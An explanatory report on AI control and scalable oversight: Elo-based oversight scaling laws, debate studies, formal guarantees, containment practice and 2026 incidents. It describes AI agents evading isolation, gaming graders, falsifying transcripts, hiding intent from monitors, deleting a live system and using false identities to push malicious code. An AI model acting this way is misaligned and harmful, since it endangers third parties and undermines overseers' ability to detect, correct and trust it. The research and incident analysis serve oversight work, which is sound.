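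The two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. In a discussion of Byrnes's post, one critic was very optimistic about staying safe with AI that is not much smarter than the smartest people, and worried mainly about much smarter systems. Pope and Belrose also allow that future AI might be less controllable in a strict sense, for example because it thinks too fast for people to supervise directly, but they argue that it would still be easy to give it human values. Their optimism about the most advanced systems therefore depends more on alignment than on people's ability to step in.

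### Which arguments threaten partial control

The containment theorem and the proof of unpredictability rule out only perfect control. Someone can accept both and still think people could stop an AI system 999 times out of 1,000. Most of the results Yampolskiy borrows from other fields have the same limitation, and so does Haider's conclusion. These findings are reasons to distrust any company that guarantees control, but we can't use them to estimate how often a given safeguard will fail.

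The arguments from conflict, speed and competition threaten partial control because they get stronger as the capability gap, the difference in ability between an AI system and its overseers, widens. When a system is faster, people have time to review fewer of its decisions. A more strategic system, if it resists control, is more likely to find gaps in its restraints. And the more useful AI becomes, the more a company gives up by holding it back. Landry's argument, if sound, would threaten even an AI's own attempts to protect people, but only after people had handed over all of industry.

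None of these arguments is a proof, and each depends on facts that could turn out either way. People might keep most of the control they have now if the gap is modest, but a large gap might leave them with an off switch they have no good reason to trust. Researchers have begun to measure how quickly oversight weakens as the gap widens.

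## How much does oversight weaken as AI outgrows its overseers?

Scalable oversight means methods by which weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise stronger AI systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a game between language models, in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an evader. The paper estimates how the overseer's chance of winning changes with the capability gap, much as chess ratings turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning.

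### From a rating gap to a probability

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. If the evader's rating in a game exceeds the overseer's by some gap, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

If the overseer and the evader have equal ratings, the overseer's chance of winning, p, is 50%. If the evader is 200 points ahead, p is 1/(1 + 3.16), or 24%, and if it is 400 points ahead, p is 1/11, or 9%. Each further 400 points divides the overseer's odds by ten. To be reliable enough to win 999 games out of 1,000, the overseer would need a rating 1,200 points above the evader's.

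This formula uses the gap in skill at one particular game, which may differ from the gap in general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an evader. They measured general ability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They propose that skill at a game rises with general ability between a floor and a ceiling. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, and getting slightly smarter doesn't help. Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points of skill, until the model plays as well as anyone can and more ability adds nothing.

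To check the curve, the researchers had language models write programs for a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Skill was flat among the weakest models, rose among stronger ones, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve.

The ceiling matters for partial control because extra intelligence stops helping the evader when an oversight task is simple enough for a weak overseer to do perfectly. The protective relays on the city's power grid come close to this, since they work even if no one understands the AI.

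### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then measured skill in four games that stand in for real oversight.

| Game | What the overseer does | What happens as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find one secret opponent | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Judges improve, debaters stay about level |
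| Backdoor Code | An auditor checks computer programs for a hidden function | Both sides improve, the evaders faster |
| Wargames | A monitor in a role-played story tries to keep a company's AI from escaping | Monitors improve, evaders stay about level |

In three of the four games, general ability helps the overseer more than the evader, so if two equally able models improved together, the game would shift in the overseer's favour. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, the overseer's advantage shrinks as both sides improve. But that advantage is large to begin with, and even the strongest evaders did not clearly beat the weakest overseers more than half the time.

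### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer might do better by overseeing the strongest system through a chain of intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, people trust the second model too and use it to oversee a third, and so on up to the system they want to control. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

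Suppose the target's general rating is 500 points above the first overseer's, and its skill at evading is 300 points above the first overseer's skill at overseeing. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, so the two curves have equal slopes. With n equal steps, Engels and colleagues' formula for the whole chain becomes

p(n) = [1 + 10^((300 − 500 + 500/n)/400)]^(−n)

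| Steps | General gap at each step | Skill gap at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 100 | −100 | 64% | 11% |

A second step helps because it makes each game much more even, but further steps lower the chance that the whole chain succeeds. An evader as able as its overseer would still have an evading skill 200 points below the overseer's skill, so the overseer would win 76% of the time. Smaller steps bring the overseer's chance of winning each game closer to 76% but never above it, and every added step is another chance to fail. With ten steps, the chain would succeed only 3% of the time.

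So a chain can help only if the oversight method is already good. If the overseer's advantage at equal ability were 800 points instead of 200, the same formula would give 85% for one step and 93% for three. With no advantage at equal ability, one step would always be best, as Engels and colleagues prove for curves of equal slope.

They also estimated how often oversight would succeed in each of the four games at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

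These figures are extrapolations. The 14 models in the study had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range and that neither side's performance levels off. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they played evaders because researchers told them to. A system trained to evade oversight may behave differently. Chatbot Arena also partly measures what people like to read. The links of a real chain may not be independent, so one mistake could make later ones more or less likely.

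The method is more useful than the particular numbers, and it also gives a way to estimate how long control might last. If people must repeat the whole process at regular intervals, and each round fails with the same probability q, the chance of still having control halves after ln(1/2)/ln(1 − q) rounds. That is between six and seven rounds at a failure rate of 10%, and 69 rounds at 1%. If each round came with a new generation of AI every six months, control would have a half-life of about three years at the 10% rate and 34 years at the 1% rate. Both half-lives would be shorter if the gap between the AI and its overseers widened with each generation.

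### What measurements from 2026 add

Newer studies confirm that the capability gap can matter greatly, but its effect varies by task. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether judges could detect deception by agents, using four sizes of one model family in each role, for 16 pairs in all. Language-model judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found, in a small set of tasks, that an agent with hidden reasoning was more likely to do unassigned work without an AI monitor catching it the further its ability exceeded the monitor's.

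The capability gap had a smaller effect in *LLM Wardens* (2026), which added a third model, the "warden", to conversations where one model was trying to manipulate another. The manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the model it protected, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Adding a warden therefore made far more difference than making it more capable. Several of the wardens also interfered with harmless conversations.

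*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI monitors on blocking requests in which a field contained the wrong kind of value, and found that more capable models did not do detectably better. A 20-line program can do this task perfectly, but the monitors fell short of the best possible result by 39.1 points on average. Telling them what to compare reduced the shortfall to 16.2 points, which shows that overseers can fail because nobody has told them what to look for. With only nine models, the study could have missed a moderate effect of capability.

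Simple, explicit checks like that program are the best candidates for the ceiling on Engels and colleagues' curve. *FormalJudge* tested a method that uses formal verification. Its accuracy stayed above 90% whatever the size of the agent, and differed little between small and large judges. The method works only where people can state precisely what counts as a violation. Engineers can define an overloaded power line, but it is much harder to define a violation in a plan to reorganise a hospital.

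Debate is meant for questions whose answers researchers cannot verify, although they often test it on questions whose answers they can. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose answers to coding and logic problems, a second copy criticise them, and a weaker model judge whether they were correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

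A critic helped the judge when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them. Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, became a better judge with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5%. A capability gap can therefore be useful if some of the stronger AI's ability is used to help the overseer. But Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. Both the AI being overseen and the AI meant to help would then be using their greater ability against the overseer.

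Findings differ on whether longer debates help. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference and that one independent critique provided most of the benefit. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge given an extra rebuttal nearly matched the results of a standard judge without one. Both findings could be right, because the second study used debate to train models, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

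Weaker overseers may also help by offering criticism instead of a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a stronger model performed better when it revised its answers after a weak model criticised them. This requires less of the overseer, but it relies on the stronger model to use the criticism well.

### When the overseer is a person

The evidence on debate is more encouraging when the judges are people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 participants on little-known developments in science and technology, with questions and participants chosen so that about half started with a mistaken belief. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI arguing for one answer didn't help.

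AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. This is a problem for plans to automate oversight by replacing the human judge with a weaker model. People were still wrong about 42% of the time after reading a debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

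Other methods have worked less well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people answers from GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Participants who checked the answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with AI had outperformed either alone. Part of the benefit probably came from people who already knew things the model did not, an advantage that will shrink as models learn more.

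People may also become worse overseers as they use AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that users treat fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is correct. Experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to match what it will do, and assume that code is right if it passes its tests. The capability gap can then widen both because the AI improves and because its overseers check less.

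Even if the capability gap between AI systems and their overseers stays constant, overseers could lose access to information they now rely on. The UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for a report it summarises in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The report found that current oversight methods largely work but depend on features of today's models that may not last, such as reasoning in text that people can read. Developers don't routinely track many of these features, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. Scalable oversight protocols such as debate remain largely experimental, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

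### A guarantee for an AI that can ask first

These experiments don't guarantee anything about the next system. Two papers by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati offer mathematical guarantees, but these apply only if the papers' assumptions hold.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes an AI that chooses at each step whether to act on its own ("play") or defer to a person ("ask"). At the same time, the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The person can replace the AI's action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the person oversees. If the AI plays, its action goes ahead even when the person chooses to oversee. Safety therefore depends on the AI's corrigibility, and Overman and Bayati study incentives that would lead the AI to ask.

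The central theorem is that, under two assumptions, if the AI benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the switch can't make the person worse off. The first assumption is that each side's total expected reward splits into two parts:

- AI's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the person's choices
- Person's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the AI's choices

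When the AI switches, the person's choices stay the same, so the AI can gain only if the shared part rises. The person gets the same increase. But the person's separate part might fall, so Overman and Bayati also assume that it doesn't, which means that people must get no separate benefit from being asked.

Much of the difficulty of alignment lies in satisfying the first assumption. The simplest way is to give both sides the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, since anything that helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as a specification for designers to meet, and they bound the loss if designers only come close. If each side's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from the AI's switch, where γ is the weight of each step's rewards relative to those of the step before. With γ at 0.99, the bound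 is 400κ, so a small disagreement at each step could still allow a large total loss.

They also prove that if a shared reward penalises unsafe actions, questions and oversight, some safe arrangement uses the least oversight, provided any safe arrangement exists. Neither side could then reduce the penalty further by safely changing its own behaviour alone. If each correction lowers task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

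Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a simple grid world with patches of lava that the AI had not encountered in training. The simulated person didn't know the way to the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The AI and the person learned to reach the goal without any violations, with the person overseeing about 28% of steps. This overseer was worse than the AI at finding the route but could always recognise danger, which overseers of a far more capable system might not be able to do.

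In a second test, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and only 3.9% of the safe ones. But the same 30-billion-parameter language model played both the AI and the person, so the test had no human overseer and no capability gap between the two. It shows that two models can learn to coordinate.

### A guarantee that tolerates a hostile AI

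Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, no longer assume that the AI cooperates. Their method works in four steps:

1. The AI proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. The options always include a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. Weaker overseers score every option. An option's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the default's scores.
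3. The method picks the option with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, where λ is a number that sets how cautious the system is.
4. Someone observes whether the action did harm. λ then changes by η × (harm − α), where harm is 1 or 0 in the simplest case, α is the rate of harm that people will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ reacts.

Suppose people tolerate harm in 5% of actions and set η to 0.3. A harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one, so caution stays level when one action in 20 does harm. If harm is more frequent, caution keeps rising until the system chooses the default every time.

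Overman and Bayati prove that over any number N of actions, the average rate of harm is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1)/N

where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the system always chooses the default. If λ starts at 0 and λ_safe is 3, the second term is 11/N. It adds 11 percentage points to the limit after 100 actions, but only one point after 1,100. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the system faces.

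The capability gap isn't a term in this formula, but it affects the overseers' scores. If overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, λ_safe must be very high, and the system gives up many useful actions to stay safe. If they can't distinguish the two at all, the penalty is zero and no amount of caution will stop the action. Up to that point, weaker overseers mainly make the AI less useful.

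Oversight greatly reduced the share of problems solved in a test on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several solutions to each, and half the time the researchers told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution. With a target sabotage rate of 5%, the system chose a sabotaged solution in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the minimal safe solution would have solved 12.0%. Without oversight, the system solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of its chosen solutions were sabotaged.

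The guarantee also requires someone to observe the harm. The researchers knew which solutions they had sabotaged, but in ordinary use nobody might notice a hidden flaw for months. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors in observing harm do little damage in the long run. Harm that people consistently miss is more serious, because the method would count it as safe and become less cautious. A more capable AI would probably be better at causing harm that people miss.

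Even with perfect observation, the method controls only an average. That may be acceptable for software flaws that engineers can repair, but Overman and Bayati warn that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method increases caution only after harm has happened, which is too late if the first harmful action is irreversible.

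## How well do technical safeguards keep partial control today?

Companies already use several other safeguards on their AI systems. They test a model before they use it, restrict its permissions, isolate it from other computers, monitor its work, inspect what happens inside it, and keep the means to shut it down. Some of these safeguards failed in 2026. Companies and outside investigators have since described those incidents in detail, so there is now evidence from real failures as well as from experiments.

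### Limiting an agent from outside

Developers often don't know everything a model can do or how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2025), focuses on three things that people can decide without knowing either: the system's deployment context (what people use it for and the environment it runs in), its affordances and its permissions.

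Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to maintain its software, which stores patient records, reports laboratory results and sends prescriptions to the pharmacy. The staff first consider how high the stakes are in the deployment context. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military uses and AI research as high-stakes, and a hospital belongs with them. The staff then look for failures that could spread from one system to another. They might discover that the pharmacy's dosing program reads laboratory results directly. If the agent changed the units in which the hospital stores a blood test, the dosing program could recommend a wrong dose even though the agent had never touched that program.

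For each affordance, the staff ask whether the task requires it. The agent needs a copy of the software to work on, but it doesn't need the open internet if staff fetch approved updates for it. They also consider every use that each remaining affordance would allow, including uses nobody intends. The agent could use an email account meant for reporting faults to send patient records to a stranger. To prevent this, the hospital can set its mail server to block any message from the agent to anyone except the IT desk.

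Permissions follow the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security that gives a program only the authority its task requires. The hospital's agent may read error logs and propose changes, but a person installs them. Stix and colleagues also ask organisations to consider the drawbacks of requiring human approval. If the records system crashes at three in the morning, waiting for a technician delays treatment. The hospital might therefore let the agent restart a program without approval but require it for anything that affects doses.

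*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had more authority than its task needed. In December 2025, the agent was assigned a routine bug at Amazon's cloud-computing business. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Access controls that blocked the agent from deleting the live system would have prevented this.

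These limits work only as long as people keep them in place. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. The hospital's agent could report that it can't repair an urgent fault without an administrator's password, and the technician on duty may have no way to tell whether this is true. People can also loosen the limits without being manipulated. Bollinger and colleagues found that operators who come to trust a useful agent check it less and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give.

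Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen AI systems' access further. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. Even in a well-aligned system, an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger. The framework limits how much harm an agent can do, though it also makes the agent somewhat less useful. It can't remove the danger entirely, because an agent with enough access to repair the dosing program could also break it.

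### Testing a model and looking inside it

Testing before use shows how a model behaves in situations that testers create. The hospital could run its agent for a month on a copy of its systems and learn a good deal about the agent's ordinary mistakes. It would learn less about how the agent handles rare emergencies, and little about behaviour that appears only when the agent doesn't think it is being tested.

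IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a new 24-hour review for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its earlier models, before employees could use it widely as an agent. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, adds that a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the model when employees were already using it.

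Researchers can also inspect a model's internals, which can reveal reasoning that the model leaves out of its written notes. IST describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from an automated grader but did not mention this in its notes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* recounts a case in which a model accidentally saw the correct answer to a question and submitted it, but widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Researchers found that "features" related to avoiding suspicion were active. Features are patterns of internal activity that researchers associate with particular concepts. Anthropic did not observe this concealment in the final version of the model.

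Inspecting a model's internal features can reveal things that its written reasoning does not. But researchers have to interpret what each feature means, and a model may deceive in ways that activate none of the features they know. Someone also has to choose which of the model's many actions to examine, and then act on what they find.

### Isolation, monitoring and shutdown

Isolation works whatever goals a model has, as long as people set it up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which they did not. Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

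Anthropic had trouble finding these incidents afterwards. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions and identified three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, it found relevant transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incidents of similar severity. Searching transcripts can establish what happened, but Anthropic found the fourth incident seven months after it occurred, far too late to prevent it.

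Shutdown stops a system that people know about and can reach. It doesn't reverse what the system has already done, and people may hesitate to shut down a system they depend on, such as the AI that runs the city's power grid. They must also notice that something is wrong. In two incidents that came to light in July 2026, noticing took about two months in one and up to three days in the other.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

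On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They used a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose without fully considering how else agents could use it. About 700 of those 1,200 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

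Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. The test's designers had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, so they tried to trick the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built this check. The agents could have reported that the task was impossible, but their belief in a stricter safeguard led them to attempt a more elaborate form of cheating.

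OpenAI's monitoring had missed earlier warning signs. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) recounts from OpenAI's own report that agents first opened unauthorised channels in May. The company noticed only in mid-July, after Hugging Face, the victim, had caught the break-in and disclosed it.

Investigators later recovered much of the record. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

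The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether people could have stopped the agents at the height of the attack.

In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that five agents also got into its own systems on 19 July, where they ran commands on research computers and changed evaluation settings. A failure of isolation can therefore undermine testing too, because if agents can alter a test, people can't safely use its results to decide what the agents may do next.

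Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed security tests in which their models broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Torreggiani and colleagues. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, discovered its own incident on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%).

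In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats this as severe dishonesty.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped from isolation. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It did both to measure everything the models could do. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to the agent unless it exceeded its scope, but it exceeded its scope in some runs with correct instructions too.

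People prevented the worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days.

AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. It found no resulting real-world harm. But stopping one agent did not undo all its effects on the others, because later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left.

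AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The barrier around AISI's own systems held, but no agent tried to break through it. AISI is now restricting internet access more precisely and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

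### Why the evidence did not stop Mythos 5

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it what it thought of the situation.

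After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

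Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that allowed it to carry on with its task. For example, it sometimes argued that its environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, although it really was 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but they cannot confirm this without more information about Anthropic's training process.

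Such reasoning makes monitoring harder, because monitors often rely on what a model writes about its own actions. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Layers of safeguards protect less when they can fail for the same reason. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 100, and a monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the two failures are independent, a harmful attempt gets past the monitor once in 1,000 tasks. But if the same false belief both causes the attempt and misleads the monitor, the rate could be close to once in 100.

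Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, running each scenario several times. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test and, when it didn't try, the main obstacle stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|
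| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, which a more capable model might overcome. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, even though they more often cited scope or harm in their reasoning when they held back. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, which is more reassuring. Still, a model that never attacks in 300 runs could have a true attack rate of up to about 1%, which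 would matter if it carried out millions of tasks.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, possibly because they were better aligned. But they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which change explains the drop in attacks. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it took them to be real.

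### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. Part of its argument is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed.

Anthropic also thinks safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe if a model's misalignment were known or appeared only in certain contexts. If the misalignment were both pervasive and unnoticed, it rates prevention as only "somewhat likely". For the most dangerous kind of model, then, the argument relies more on the claim that Anthropic hasn't built one than on people's ability to restrain it. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including a sudden change in relevant abilities as models grow larger.

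Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

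Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities weakens with each new generation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and drawing on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI speeds up AI development, the limits that now keep the risk low will disappear sooner.

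In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR also reported gaps in how OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents as of July. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This should reduce unmonitored activity, but a monitor can still misclassify the activity it checks.

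### What depends on the AI's present limits

The best-supported forms of control are those that people enforce outside the model. AISI could stop every run within an hour once it knew there was a problem, and the maintainer could refuse the code regardless of any support from false identities. Similarly, a missing network connection restricts the model whether or not the model treats its environment as a simulation. These barriers have failed through configuration errors and unforeseen uses, so they are trustworthy only where someone has checked them. The evidence comes from today's agents, so it can't establish how well the same barriers would hold against much more capable ones.

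There is less reason to rely on people noticing trouble. In the UK test, the agent's traffic was unusual enough to trigger a general alarm, its false identities did not persuade the maintainer, and investigators could read much of what the agents had written while they worked. More capable agents might leave fewer traces and deceive people more convincingly. Testing has a similar problem, because newer models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing their alignment.

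*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that safeguards may keep an adequate margin of safety even while the gap between capability and control widens, so control won't necessarily fail as soon as models improve. It also points out that a gap that stays constant may already be unsafe. Neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, so people can't simply calculate how much margin remains.

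The hospital can still judge its safeguards one by one. It has good reason to rely on backups that the agent cannot reach, and on a pharmacist who checks unusual doses before a patient receives them. It has much less reason to rely on the agent's account of what it changed, or on a test that an earlier version of the agent passed.

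## What can law and regulation add?

The hospital can check its own backups and mail server, but it can't make the company that supplies its agent reveal what testers found, and it has no say in whether that company trains a more capable version next month. Engineers can build a monitor or an off switch, but unless the law requires otherwise, the company decides whether to use it and whether to tell anyone when it fails.

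Law can compel a developer to disclose what it knows, let outsiders check, and stop work it would rather continue. These powers are part of what Rosenbacke and colleagues call institutional control. Law can't supply the technical half of control. An order to shut down a system achieves nothing if the switch doesn't work or if, as in the city without dispatchers, nobody dares to use it.

### Europe's powers and the gap before release

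The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. These companies must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, guard against theft, and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

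Most of the detail on loss of control is in the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories must assess four risks for every such model: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The Code treats control as people's ability to reliably direct, modify and shut down a model, and doesn't require that anyone understand it. Signatories also agree not to go ahead with a model if its risk is above the level they have declared acceptable, but each company sets its own level.

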